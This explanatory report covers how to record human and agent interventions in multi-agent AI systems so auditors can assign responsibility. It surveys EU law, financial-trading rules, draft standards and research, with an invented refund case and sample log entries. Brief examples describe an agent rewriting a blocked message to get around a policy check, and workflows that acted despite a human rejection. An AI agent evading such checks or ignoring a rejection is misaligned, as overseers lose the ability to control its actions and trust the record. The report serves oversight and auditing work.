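# Recording who intervened, when and why in multi-agent AI systems, so that outside auditors can trace responsibility

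## What an intervention record is and why an outside auditor needs one

A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents that pass work and instructions to one another, usually alongside people and ordinary software. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose actions and then carries them out, such as sending an email, changing a database entry or paying an invoice. Typically, one agent plans, another executes and a third checks. An intervention occurs when a person, an agent or an automatic rule halts, blocks, changes, approves, redirects or releases what another agent is doing. An intervention record is the stored entry that shows who intervened, when, on what, under what authority and for what stated reason.

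Some laws require companies to keep logs, but the practical need arises when something has gone wrong and someone who was not there has to work out who was responsible. That person might be a regulator, an insurer's investigator or an auditor hired by the company. They depend on what the system recorded at the time, because running it again may not reproduce what happened. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) points out that agents may act differently on prompts that look identical, partly because the model's output is somewhat random and partly because the data around it change.

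Six cyber-security agencies from five countries wrote that guidance. CISA (2026), the US civilian agency among them, announced it on 1 May and named "accountability gaps" as one of the new risks. The guidance gives the example of a group of agents that approve payments or update records together and produce a wrong outcome. The planning, retrieval and execution agents each made a small decision within a limited remit, and the logs are fragmented, so nobody can tell which component or design choice caused the error.

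### The parties and what they can do to one another

An auditor needs to distinguish between the two parts of an agent, the model and the harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026) gives the usual definition of the harness as everything in the agent except the model. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites an example from Anthropic's documentation, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. (Machine-learning researchers also use "harness" to mean a suite of tests.) *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the model does the reasoning, while the harness calls the tools, keeps the memory, routes messages between agents and instruments every step for logging. When a model decides to pay a refund, the harness makes the payment and usually writes the log entry too. A fault can lie in either part, so an auditor has to investigate the same software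 that usually writes the log.

A principal is any party that can act and that others can hold to account: a person, an organisation, or an agent acting for one. The six agencies recommend building each agent as a distinct principal with its own cryptographic keys, so that its actions are not confused with another agent's. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) uses a narrower term, "human principal", for a natural person whom a register names as authorised to decide. Sato's text is an Internet-Draft, a proposal for an internet standard that may never become one. The two usages are compatible, because identifying an agent separately helps the auditor trace the person or organisation behind it but does not make the agent answerable in court.

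Principals can intervene in at least eight ways:

- halt: stop an action that is under way or about to run, until somebody decides what to do with it
- block: prevent an action from starting, usually under a fixed rule
- edit: change the content of an action, such as an amount or a recipient, and let it go on
- approve: permit an action that was waiting for permission
- refuse: deny permission to an action that was waiting for it
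- redirect: send the agent off to do something else instead
- release a halt: lift an earlier halt so that the action continues
- take over: do the work in the agent's place

Real systems categorize interventions differently. Sato's draft lets a human choose among six decisions: approve, approve with constraints, redirect, terminate the session, defer, and approve with payment, which grants a stalled task more resources. "Approve with constraints" combines an approval with something close to an edit, while "defer" only gives the human more time. The draft also lets an operator configure the system to approve some lower-stakes actions automatically if the human doesn't answer in time, provided that the access policy permits the action. In that case a rule has intervened, and an entry containing only the word "approved" would hide the fact that no person reviewed the action.

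Interventions include approvals and releases as well as stops. Approvals and releases can change an outcome just as much, but they are easier to overlook because the work continues afterwards.

### The misdirected refund

The following case is invented. A company uses agents to pay refunds, with a human supervisor who can overrule them.

| Time | Party | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:01:58.0 | Planner agent | Passes a wrong account number to the payment agent |
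| 10:02:11.4 | Checker agent | Halts the $48,000 refund |
| 10:02:14.3 | Human supervisor | Releases the halt, giving the reason "confirmed with customer by phone" |
| 10:02:15.0 | Payment agent | Sends the payment, and the company loses the money |

Later the phone system shows no call to the customer that day.

The incident lasted seventeen seconds and contained two interventions, the halt and the release. The planner's mistake was not an intervention, because the planner was only handing on work as usual. The release came 2.9 seconds after the halt, which is too short for a phone call. The supervisor could have meant a call earlier in the day, so the phone system's records matter, although they would not show a call from a private mobile.

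The harness will probably have produced a debugging trace of those seventeen seconds, containing prompts, model outputs, tool calls and how long each one took. Engineers read a trace to find out why a program went wrong. They may delete it after a week, and it hardly matters to them if it leaves out who pressed the release button. An audit record is for someone who has to judge conduct, so it must include the parties' identities, their authority and the approvals they gave, and it must be kept until the audit. The rationale is the reason for an intervention as stated by whoever made it, and in this case it is five words long.

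More logging does not turn a trace into an audit record. The six agencies warn that agent logs are often huge, repetitive and loosely structured, which makes them harder to search. *Auditable Agents*, a position paper by Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), makes a related argument about observability, which means monitoring a system while it runs. It argues that a dashboard can hold every prompt and tool name and still lack the approvals, the caller's identity or any protection against tampering. It also argues that a human override in particular "still needs provenance", meaning a record of where it came from.

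The demand that agents record their reasons is older than language-model agents. *Towards Auditability Requirements Specification Using an Agent-Based Approach* (de Albuquerque, Nunes and colleagues, 2020) describes an experimental system built for Brazil's Superior Labor Court to assign lawsuits to judges. Each time an agent changed information, it had to record the date, the actors, the location, the status of the case and a justification. In a run over 309,332 real lawsuits, 55 agents wrote 27,574,903 log entries, about 89 per lawsuit, and a viewer let users follow the assignment of any case. Because the agents chose by explicit rules, the reason the viewer displayed for an assignment was the rule that had actually produced it.

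That is no longer safe to assume with people and language models. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) requires an agent's audit trail to record why the agent acted as well as what it did, but the sample code for an ordinary action fills in only a timestamp, a session, an action name and a phase. The reason needs its own field, and what is entered there can be strong or weak. In the design of *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026), a supervising agent that rejects a proposal logs which formal condition the proposal would have broken, which an auditor can check. Sato's draft calls for a "Decision Rationale Record" from a human who terminates a session, which the software stores separately from the event log and links to it by an identifier. The software must check that the required fields are present but must not judge the quality of the text in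 them, so an entry such as "Confirmed with customer by phone" would pass.

### What an audit has to deliver

Nian and colleagues distinguish three terms that people tend to use loosely. Accountability is the goal, meaning that an auditor can tell whether the system followed its rules and who must answer for any breach. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is the work of reconstructing the system's behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. Even excellent auditors cannot provide accountability if the system was never auditable. The loss is often permanent, because nobody can recover information that was never recorded and left no trace elsewhere.

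They model a run of the system as a sequence of steps. Each step has a type, an input, an output, a timestamp and a context, which can include the state of any approval and the chain of callers. For the checker's halt, the type is "halt", the input is the pending refund, the output is a stopped payment and the timestamp is 10:02:11.4. Every step also belongs to a phase of the run and has a responsibility chain leading from the component that acted back to the principal who started the task.

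An auditor should be able to use such a record to reach a five-part verdict, which Nian and colleagues write as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ).

| Part of the verdict | The auditor's question | In the refund case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s, the action | What happened? | The payment that left at 10:02:15.0 |
| c, the context | In what context? | A wrong account number, a halt, and a release 2.9 seconds later |
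| ν, compliance | Did it comply with a stated policy? | Depends on the policy, and on whether the record holds the fields needed to test it |
| r, the responsible party | Who was responsible? | The planner, the supervisor and the payment agent are candidates, as are the people who set them up |
| σ, integrity | Can the auditor trust the evidence? | Depends on whether anyone could have altered the entries unnoticed |

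Context should have its own place in the record, as an example from Nian and colleagues shows. An agent queries customer records and sends an email, and the log contains both actions. It omits that the agent first tried to send a different message, a policy check blocked it, the agent rewrote the text, and a human approved the second attempt. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from one in which the agent worked its way around a rule. The refund log would have the same gap if it left out the halt and the release. It would show a planner that made a mistake and a payment agent that followed instructions, but not the supervisor's involvement.

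Compliance can be "comply", "violate" or "undecidable from the record". Suppose the company's rule is that a halted payment may leave only after a supervisor releases it. If the entry shows who released the payment and that this person held the supervisor's role, the payment complied, even if the company lost money. If the entry doesn't give the person's role, compliance is undecidable from the record. Now suppose the rule also requires a call to the customer first. The release entry contains only a claim that the call took place, so the auditor has to check the phone system. Nian and colleagues cover only rules that a machine can check in this way, so their scheme does not try to settle whether the supervisor took reasonable care.

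Finding the responsible party is harder when people intervene. In the refund case, the chain runs from whoever asked for the refund, through the planner, to the payment agent. The checker and the supervisor intervene from outside this chain, so an auditor who reconstructed only how the task was handed down would miss them both, even if that reconstruction were perfect. Nian and colleagues allow for an approval step within the chain. For outcomes with several joint causes, they replace the chain with a network of who influenced whom, which seems to fit this case better.

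They argue that each of the five parts can fail while the other four hold, and that integrity underlies the rest. They offer no formal proof that five parts are enough, and they have not yet audited a deployed system from start to finish. No part of the verdict directly covers whether a stated reason was true. In the refund case, if the supervisor typed something false at 10:02:14.3 and the system preserved it unaltered, the entry would still pass on integrity, which only protects it from later changes.

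### The auditor's four questions

For interventions, it helps to ask who changed the course of events, with what authority, for what reason, and whether the change mattered.

An auditor needs to know who intervened and whether they had the authority to do so. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) calls for systems to record human approvals, overrides and corrections alongside the agents' decisions, so that organisations can assign responsibility between people and agents. In the refund case, the auditor would want to know whether the release came from the supervisor's own account and whether the supervisor was authorised to release a payment of this size. The auditor would also want to know what reason the supervisor gave and whether that reason actually led to the release.

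Whether an intervention mattered sounds like a question for philosophers, but it has a very practical side, because a recorded decision does not always control what happens next. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested this by running the same work twice, once with an approval and once with a rejection, and checking what the system actually did. They replayed public workflows from n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, with the outside services intercepted. Of 59 workflows that allowed a fair comparison, four carried out the protected action after a human had pressed Reject. Three of the four never looked at the answer. One sent a customer a response, one queued a video for production and one published a social media post. The fourth did enter its rejection branch, and there it set the status to "Approved". All four contained an approval step,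 so an auditor who checked only that such a step existed would have passed them. (Deng and colleagues picked workflows whose approval paths they could interpret, so four in 59 is not an estimate for workflows in general.)

Approved work can also go undone. In CrewAI, a framework for building agents, the harness lost track of approved steps when it resumed certain paused tasks with parallel or branching paths. In 336 of 672 approved runs, the work never happened, even though the approval stayed on file. After Deng and colleagues fixed how the harness tracked these steps, all 672 runs finished. The models themselves failed less often. Three of them left seven of 300 approved tasks unfinished and never carried out an action that the human had denied.

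In the refund case, then, the timestamps alone do not prove that the supervisor was responsible for the loss, even though the payment left 0.7 seconds after the release. If the checker's halt never reached the payment system, the money would have gone out whatever the supervisor did. The auditor needs evidence that the payment was stopped between 10:02:11.4 and 10:02:14.3, and that the release restarted it.

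## Finding out what the law requires to be recorded

Whether the refund company has that evidence depends partly on what the law required it to keep, which was probably very little. The closest thing to a general rule is the European Union's AI Act. From December 2027, the Act will require certain systems to log events automatically, and the companies that supply and use them will have to keep the logs for at least six months. Those systems must also let a person override them, but nobody has to record the reason for an override.

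### Which systems the AI Act covers

The logging duties apply only to AI systems that count as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification, hiring and credit scoring. Annex I lists product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts, and some AI systems count as high-risk because they are products covered by those laws or safety components of such products. The Act divides the duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. A company that builds refund agents for its own use would be both.

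Paying refunds is not on the Annex III list, so the misdirected refund probably falls outside the logging rules. Suppliers of general-purpose agents can be less sure that the rules don't apply to them. The law firm Hogan Lovells reads the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) to mean that a system is high-risk if its documentation does not consistently limit or exclude high-risk uses, and warns that this could include agentic systems. Adding human oversight does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category.

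### What the articles demand

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must be able to capture events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, monitoring it after sale, and monitoring it in use.

For most systems, the article doesn't list the fields to record or mention approvals, overrides or the identity of whoever intervened. In a high-risk version of the refund system, a halt and its release would be hard to leave out, because they matter to anyone monitoring the system in use. But an entry reading "halt released, 10:02:14.3", with no name, could arguably satisfy the article.

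Remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, has a stricter minimum. The logs of these systems must cover:

- the start and end of each use, with date and time
- the reference database against which the system checked the input
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

The last item depends on the human oversight rule in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which bars a deployer from acting on a biometric match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work. This item is the only part of Article 12 that requires the log to identify a person, and it does not require the log to show why that person accepted the match.

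Article 14 also requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers disregard, override or reverse the output, and stop the system with a button or similar procedure. Neither Article 14 nor Article 12 expressly requires a log entry when they do so.

None of the logging, oversight or retention articles requires anyone to record the reason for an override. The Act doesn't seem to avoid requiring written reasons in general, since a company that processes sensitive personal data to correct bias must record why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do. Article 86 comes closer by giving people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the deployer gives that explanation afterwards, on request, and can write it without any notes made at the time.

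Practitioners often recommend recording more than the law requires. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes proper evidence of oversight as a named reviewer, their authority to decide, the trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Article 26(2) of the Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The IAPP's list is not law, but it is a sensible way to prove compliance with that requirement.

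### How long companies must keep the logs

Providers and deployers must both keep the automatically generated logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website, sets out this duty for providers, and the sixth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26* does so for deployers. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial-services law already requires.

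Each party's duty covers only the logs it controls. If an outside vendor hosts the payment agent and the refund company runs the checker, each may hold half of the log for the seventeen seconds, and neither article requires them to combine the two halves.

The word "automatically" may matter too. The system would normally record the time of the supervisor's release automatically. It is less clear whether the five-word rationale counts as automatically recorded, since a person typed it, perhaps into a separate ticketing tool. A cautious company would keep both for the same period.

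### When the duties begin

The original date for most of these duties was 2 August 2026, and plenty of documents still give it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced it with later ones:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III
- 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I
- 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones

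The wording of the four articles has not changed. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reprints the amendments, and none of them are to Articles 12 to 16 or Article 26.

An auditor should check when a system first went on sale before assuming that it had to keep logs. Outside the public sector, a high-risk system that was on the market before the start date that applies to it comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union applies this rule to each type and model, not each unit, so a supplier can keep selling new units of an old, unchanged design without the logging duties. When companies update agents every few weeks, people will presumably disagree about which update was significant.

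Where a product-safety law already gives equivalent protection, the Commission may also limit certain duties, including those in Articles 12, 14 and 19. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. This power does not cover the deployer's duty in Article 26. The AI Act's main rules no longer cover machinery. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements, including logging, into the machinery regulation by 2 August 2028.

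### The standards that are meant to fill in the detail

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The main one for logging is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2025) previews a draft that national bodies voted on between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that the standard had reached the final-draft stage by June, but stresses that it was not yet finished. iTeh Standards lists June 2027 as the publication date of the European version.

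The draft comes closer to an intervention record than the Act does. It has a separate clause on log entries triggered by human oversight, and it defines a "controller" as an authorised human or another external agent that exercises control over the system. Under that definition, the checker agent could count as a controller, and so could the supervisor. *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineers' association VDE, summarises the information to be logged as error details, the handling of errors, timestamps, component identifiers and user IDs where privacy permits. The summary does not include the reason for an intervention.

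A second draft, EN 18229-1, connects this work to the AI Act. According to Smith, the international standard supplies the technical detail and EN 18229-1 maps it to the Act's articles. Once the EU has cited a European standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. EN 18229-1 was still out for comment in mid-2026. Companies can comply in other ways, and individual proposals are already circulating. For example, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format in which the entry for a human override, including the reason, is optional.

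### What poor records cost in court

The AI Act sets out what companies must log, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) affects what happens to a company that is sued and cannot produce its logs. The directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two.

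The directive would not help the refund company recover its $48,000, because only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. Property and data used solely for work are excluded. Suppose instead that agents run a family's heating. One agent cuts off the boiler, another party releases the cut-off, and the house burns down. The family sues the manufacturer.

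Under Article 9, the family first has to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets are protected. agentliability-eu, a website on the liability of AI agents, counts technical documentation and logs as evidence that can be disclosed. The court can also order the manufacturer to compile a new document from material it already holds, and can require evidence to be presented in an easily understandable way, so raw traces may not be enough.

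If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, and the family still has to show that the defect caused the fire, although other presumptions may help with that. In practice, this shifts the disadvantage of a missing record from the injured person to the manufacturer.

The consequences for a company depend on why the record is missing. If it has the logs but cannot find or interpret them, it risks the presumption of a defect. If it lawfully deleted them after six months, the case is less clear, because the disclosure duty covers only evidence at its disposal. The family might then rely on another part of Article 10, which helps claimants who face excessive technical difficulty and can show that a defect is likely. A company that never built legally required logging is in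 a worse position, because the directive's recitals treat the missing logging as a case for presuming a defect.

In all three situations, the company also cannot prove that its product worked. Claims can generally arise for ten years after the product went on the market, and for up to 25 if an injury is slow to appear. A manufacturer that expects to defend itself therefore has good reason to keep intervention records much longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum, as far as data-protection law allows.

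### A working precedent in securities trading

Financial firms already keep records that identify the person or algorithm behind a decision. MiFID II, the EU's law on securities markets, and its companion regulation MiFIR have applied since January 2018. When an investment firm trades, it must send its regulator a transaction report by the end of the next working day. Delegated Regulation 2017/590 sets the report's fields, which include a code for the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision within the firm and a code for the person or algorithm responsible for executing the trade.

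The rules for these codes would suit a multi-agent system quite well. A person's code comes from a national identifier. An algorithm's code must be unique to one set of program code or trading strategy, and the firm must use it consistently. If several people decide together, the firm must name the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it fixed in advance. A refund company with such a rule would have settled beforehand whether the planner or the supervisor who releases a halt is primarily responsible for a payment. The rule is useful because it identifies someone to answer for the decision, but it can't establish whose act changed the outcome.

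Trading firms must also synchronise their clocks to Coordinated Universal Time. Delegated Regulation 2017/574 allowed a maximum error of 100 microseconds for high-frequency trading, one millisecond for most other electronic trading and one second for trading by voice. Delegated Regulation 2025/1155 has since replaced it and extended the duty to more kinds of firm. Varying the tolerance with the speed of the activity makes sense for agents too, since the timestamp on a supervisor's click can be less precise than those on an exchange between two programs.

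MiFIR requires firms to keep data on orders and transactions for five years. The transaction report records who traded and when, but it has no field for why, so a regulator looking into a suspicious trade has to find the motive elsewhere, for example in emails and recorded calls. Regulators have still policed markets with order and transaction data for years, so identity and time are useful even without a recorded motive.

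### Guidance from Singapore and the United States

Neither Singapore nor the US standards agency NIST has made agent logs compulsory. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises organisations to decide in advance which actions need human approval and to check regularly that the oversight works. In July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the *Singapore Consensus*, the outcome of a scientific meeting that Singapore hosted. Its companion report on agents lists ten principles, including traceable identity, auditability, interruptibility and human oversight. The report cautions that the evidence behind the principles varies and that practices for multi-agent systems are still being researched.

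NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), also voluntary, recommends that plans for monitoring a deployed system include ways to appeal against its outputs and override them. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of agents. The centre asked for comments on how agents could log their actions and intent in a way others can verify, and on how to trace each action to a human's authorisation. Logging intent would be a step towards recording reasons, but the centre left it as an open question.

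### Who must record what

| Rule | Who | What | How long | Reason required? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Build in automatic event logging and keep the logs under their control | At least six months | No |
| AI Act, Article 12(3) | Providers of remote biometric identification | Also log times of use, database, matched input and the people who verified the result | At least six months | No |
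| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Enable people to override and stop the system; no separate duty to record it | Not applicable | No |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Keep the automatic logs under their control | At least six months | No |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers and other defendants | No duty to record, but a court can order them to disclose relevant evidence | No set period; claims can arise for ten years, or 25 for slow-appearing injuries | No |
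| MiFID II and MiFIR | Investment firms | Person or algorithm behind each investment decision and execution, with synchronised clocks | Five years | No |
| ISO/IEC 24970 (final draft, June 2026) | Organisations that adopt it | Events in operation, automated monitoring and human oversight | As long as legal or regulatory purposes require | None in VDE's summary |
| Singapore and NIST guidance | Organisations that adopt it | Human approval points and oversight; ways to override | No set period | No |

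## Choosing the fields of the record

The law rarely specifies what an intervention record must contain, so a company has to choose the fields itself, before anything goes wrong. One way is to list the questions an auditor would ask and give each one a field.

| Field | What it holds | What the auditor wants to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record identifier | A unique label for the entry | Which entry do other entries refer to? |
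| Correlation identifier | A label shared by all entries about the same piece of work | Which entries belong together? |
| Intervener | The person, agent or rule that stepped in, and its role | Who changed the course of events? |
| Target | The agent and the particular action affected | What did they step in on? |
| Trigger | The alert, halt, request or rule that came before | What prompted them? |
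| Proposed action | What the agent was about to do | What would have happened otherwise? |
| Action after the intervention | What the agent may or must do now | What did the intervention change? |
| Authority relied on | The permission, its limits and any second approver | Were they entitled to do it? |
| Policy version | The rules in force at that moment | Which rules apply? |
| Rationale | The stated reason | Why did they say they did it? |
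| Evidence consulted | The documents, calls or data they relied on | Can anyone check the reason? |
| Time | When the intervention took place | What came before and after it? |
| Result | What then happened | Did the intervention take effect? |

The correlation identifier matters most when several companies share the work. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, give the example of a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Finding out which agent went wrong requires matching the entries of everyone involved. The draft proposes a shared label for the whole job and a pointer from each entry to the one before it. The label creates a privacy risk, because anyone who sees it at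 several companies can follow the traveller from one to the next. Companies could encrypt it, or use a different label with each partner where nobody needs to match entries.

The intervener field should show whether the intervention came from a person, an agent or a rule, so that an automatic approval after a timeout isn't recorded under the supervisor's name. The target field should identify a particular action, since the payment agent may be handling dozens of refunds at once.

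The record needs to include the action both before and after the intervention. If the supervisor had cut the refund from $48,000 to $4,800, a log with only the final amount would show an ordinary small refund. Nian and colleagues describe a similar gap in a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the data returned. An auditor can see that the call happened but can't reconstruct it.

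Sharif's Agent Audit Trail, the log format that makes the entry for a human override optional, has a field for the action the agent would otherwise have taken. However, to protect privacy, it bars raw inputs and outputs from the log and stores a hash instead, a fingerprint computed from the data. With only a hash, an auditor could confirm an account number obtained from another source but couldn't read the wrong number in the log. A company that logs hashes has to keep the original data elsewhere for as long as it keeps the log.

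Authority and policy change, so the record should show what they were at the time of the intervention. If the company lowers the supervisor's limit in January, an auditor in March should not apply the new limit to a release made in November. In *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems*, Sato (2026) requires each automated permission or refusal to identify the policy, its version and the legal provision behind it. Entries about human escalations are exempt, although a person's decision is often what an auditor most wants to check. However, each session's summary includes a hash of all the policies in force, so an auditor can work out which version applied.

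The record needs separate fields for the rationale, which is a claim, and the evidence, which lets an auditor check that claim. For the supervisor's release, the evidence could be the reference number of the phone call. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) link every human decision to tickets, risk assessments or evaluation reports.

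The result usually needs its own entry because it isn't yet known when the intervention takes place. Sharif's format allows one entry before an action and another after it, with a mandatory field to show which is which. An auditor who ignores that field could badly misread the record, since "success" in an entry written before the action means only that the agent had permission to go ahead. Deng and colleagues found that approved work sometimes never happens, so the result should come from the system where the action took effect. Kühlewind and Birkholz have each outside service write its own record of the request it received, whatever the agent reports.

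### A sample record

The following entry records the supervisor's release of the halt in the refund case. The date, the labels and the $50,000 limit are invented, like the rest of the case.

```json
{
  "record_id": "int-0047",
  "correlation_id": "refund-88213",
  "type": "release_halt",
  "time": "2026-11-12T10:02:14.300Z",
  "intervener": {
    "id": "supervisor-17",
    "kind": "person",
    "role": "refund supervisor"
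  },
  "target": {
    "agent": "payment-agent",
    "action": "payment-5521"
  },
  "trigger": {
    "kind": "halt",
    "record": "int-0046",
    "raised_by": "checker-agent"
  },
  "proposed_action": "send $48,000 to account ending 7702",
  "action_after": "send $48,000 to account ending 7702",
  "authority": {
    "basis": "supervisor role",
    "release_limit_usd": 50000,
    "second_approver": "none"
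  },
  "policy_version": "refund-policy-4.2",
  "rationale": "confirmed with customer by phone",
  "evidence_consulted": "none cited",
  "result": "see later entry",
  "recorded_by": "refund-harness"
}
```

Seven tenths of a second later, the payment service adds the result:

```json
{
  "record_id": "int-0048",
  "correlation_id": "refund-88213",
  "result_of": "int-0047",
  "time": "2026-11-12T10:02:15.000Z",
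  "result": "payment sent",
  "recorded_by": "payment-service"
}
```

The proposed action and the action after the intervention are identical, including the wrong account number. The supervisor changed only whether the payment could be sent. The amount is within the $50,000 limit, so an auditor would probably next examine the rationale, for which the supervisor cited no evidence.

A new entry records the release and points back to the halt's entry, which stays unchanged. Sato's draft adopted this approach for certain policy conflicts after an earlier version let the software update the original entry, which contradicted the draft's rule that entries may only be added to the log. The payment service also needs to add a result entry showing whether the checker's halt took effect.

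Where there is nothing to report, the sample has "none" or "none cited" instead of a blank. A blank could mean that there was no second approver, that the software failed to save the name, or that nobody asked.

### What one missing field costs

Dropping the line for the second approver, which will often contain only "none", can make a rule that requires that line undecidable. Nian and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let π be a machine-checkable rule, F the set of fields required to decide it, and S the steps of the run whose entries could supply those fields, with at least one step in S. If some field in F is missing from the entries for every step in S, then π(L) = ⊥, where L is the record and ⊥ means "undecidable".

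The proof follows from the definition. An auditor can decide whether the rule was followed only if every required field appears somewhere in the relevant entries, and one required field never does.

Suppose the rule "a released halt needs a second approver" means that the approver must be someone other than the person who released the halt. The log records the time and amount of every release and approval, but not who approved. If a supervisor releases a halt and a finance manager approves the release, the company has followed its rule, but if the supervisor approves their own release, the company has broken it. The log would be identical in both cases, so an auditor could not tell from it whether the company followed the rule. More entries would not help unless they identified the approver.

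The same gap defeats every other rule about approvers, such as "only a manager may approve" or "nobody may approve a refund to a relative".

Ordinary measures of log quality can miss this problem. Nian and colleagues measure missing events by the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and missing fields by the average share of necessary fields kept for each logged action. In the example, every action appears, so the log scores 100% on the first measure. If each entry keeps three of the four fields an auditor needs, the log scores 75% on the second, even though an auditor could not tell whether any of the releases followed the rule.

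The first version of Sharif's draft had no field for whether an entry was made before or after the action. Developers who had built working software on it pointed out that a log could therefore follow the format and still provide no evidence that a policy check had ever stopped anything. Sharif made the field mandatory in the next version.

Nian and colleagues say their proposition "is not a deep result", and much depends on the word "required". Suppose the rule also requires the approval to come before the payment, and the log records that it came afterwards. The auditor can then find a breach without knowing who approved. The missing name may also be recorded elsewhere, such as in the finance system's login records. Even when the field is filled in and the rule can be decided, the verdict may still be wrong, because the finance manager may have lent the supervisor a password.

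Even so, the proposition suggests a sensible order of work. The company first writes down its rules, then lists the fields each rule requires, and only then designs the log. If it starts from whatever the harness records, it will find out only after the first incident which rules it can't check.

### Recording decisions not to intervene

Suppose the checker could only show a warning, not halt payments. The supervisor closes the warning and the $48,000 payment goes through. Nobody halted, changed or released anything, so a log of interventions would be empty, even though the supervisor had the chance to prevent the loss.

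An auditor can't tell from an empty log whether the supervisor dismissed the warning, never saw it, or never received one. A dismissal would raise questions about the supervisor's judgement. If the warning went unread, the company may have had too few people on duty, and if there was no warning, the auditor should look at the checker. The system should therefore log each warning when it appears and again if someone dismisses it.

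Approval requests need the same treatment. Nian and colleagues note that their measure of coverage cannot distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that occurred without leaving a record. They suggest marking the start and end of each phase, though they regard the measurement problem as open. For an approval request, this means one entry when the software sends it and another when it is approved, refused or withdrawn, or when it expires. Auditors can then see that a request with a start entry but no end entry is incomplete.

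Sato's draft covers several of these cases. If a request expires and the software approves the action by default, it must send the auditors a high-severity alert and add one to the session's count of automatic approvals. It must also log certain human decisions that it rejects, such as an attempt to terminate a session without the required reason. Sessions are numbered consecutively, so a lasting gap in the sequence may mean someone suppressed a record. Brief gaps can arise innocently when sessions run at the same time.

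Kühlewind and Birkholz also include actions that an agent should have escalated to a human but did not. An agent that fails to recognise the need to escalate is unlikely to log the omission, so these entries will presumably have to come from a later check.

A company can't log every moment at which somebody could have intervened. A workable limit is to log each time the system gave someone a choice or completed a check. If the checker examines a refund and lets it through, the entry should show which checks it ran. These entries also put individual decisions in context. A supervisor who dismissed the only warning of the morning made a different sort of mistake from one who dismissed the four-hundredth. In the second case, whoever set the alert threshold may share the blame.

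### Five proposed formats

The record's fields can draw on five existing proposals, but none is an established standard. Three are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many internet standards, and which lapse after six months unless renewed. Sharif's Agent Audit Trail (version 01, August 2026) and Sato's Governance Audit Record (version 06, August 2026) each have a single author. Both are marked as intended for the standards track, but this reflects only the author's aim and gives them no standing at the IETF. The third draft (version 01, September 2026) is also an individual submission, by Kühlewind of Ericsson and Birkholz of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT. It is meant to be informational and lists specifications that others would still have to write. The other two proposals are research papers, one by Ojewale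 and colleagues and one by Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*.

The proposals differ most in what they treat as the thing to record. Kühlewind and Birkholz have four types of record:

- interaction records, for prompts, approvals, refusals and other exchanges with users or between agents
- action records, for what happened at the point where an action took effect
- delegation records, for authority that one party passes to another
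- authorization transition records, for changes in what a party may do

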